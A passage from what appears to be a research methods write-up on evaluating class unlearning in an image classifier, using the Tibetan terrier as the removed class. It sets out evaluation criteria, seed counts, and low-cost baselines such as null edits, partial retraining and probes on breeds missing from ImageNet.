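| Did other classes suffer? | Every remaining class, with a correction for multiple tests | Original and retrained networks | A significant loss that retraining does not cause |
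| Does the removal hold elsewhere? | Probes and relearning on photographs from another source and on drawings | Retrained networks on the same pictures | Better recognition than in the retrained networks |
| Is the result repeatable? | Five training seeds and an edit-by-class matrix for six breeds | Spread across seeds and breeds | A failure that the average conceals |

The criteria for the feature and relearning tests depend on the goal. If the goal is to delete data, a score far below that of the retrained networks would also count against the edit. If the goal is to remove a capability, researchers should decide in advance how many photographs and training steps someone should need to restore the classifier's ability to recognize the breed.

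If the method trains the network further, the masked network should first get the same amount of extra training on all classes.

Five training seeds are a compromise, because if the results varied as much as UNSIR's forget accuracy did, their average would still have a standard error of about 3.5 points. The study should report the result for each seed and add seeds if the results vary widely.

### When retraining is too expensive

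Some comparisons don't require retraining a model. A network trained without a class label never predicts that label, so its forget accuracy must be zero. Null edits, masking and paired comparisons with the original network also take little compute. They can show whether the edit suppresses the breed's label, whether the choice of what to edit mattered, and how much accuracy users would lose.

A single network retrained without several unrelated classes, such as the Tibetan terrier, a type of boat and a musical instrument, can be used to evaluate several edits. Leaving out the boat should have little effect on how the network represents dogs. Another option is to train small networks on the dog classes alone, with and without Tibetan terriers. Comparing them would show whether retraining without the terrier tends to improve or worsen recognition of the Lhasa apso, although the size of the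 effect might differ in a larger network.

Breeds missing from ImageNet offer a rough baseline for probes. Researchers could collect photographs of several such breeds and measure how well a probe separates each one using the original network's features. If a probe separates Tibetan terriers much better than this using the edited network's features, the edited network probably still contains something it learned from the deleted class. The comparison needs several breeds because some are more distinctive than others, and it cannot establish that the edit matches retraining.

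A study without a retrained model can still support the claim that an edit suppresses the concept in the classifier's output, and can report the damage relative to the original network. It should not claim that the edit removed the concept from the network's representations, or that a better edit could have avoided the damage to neighbouring classes.
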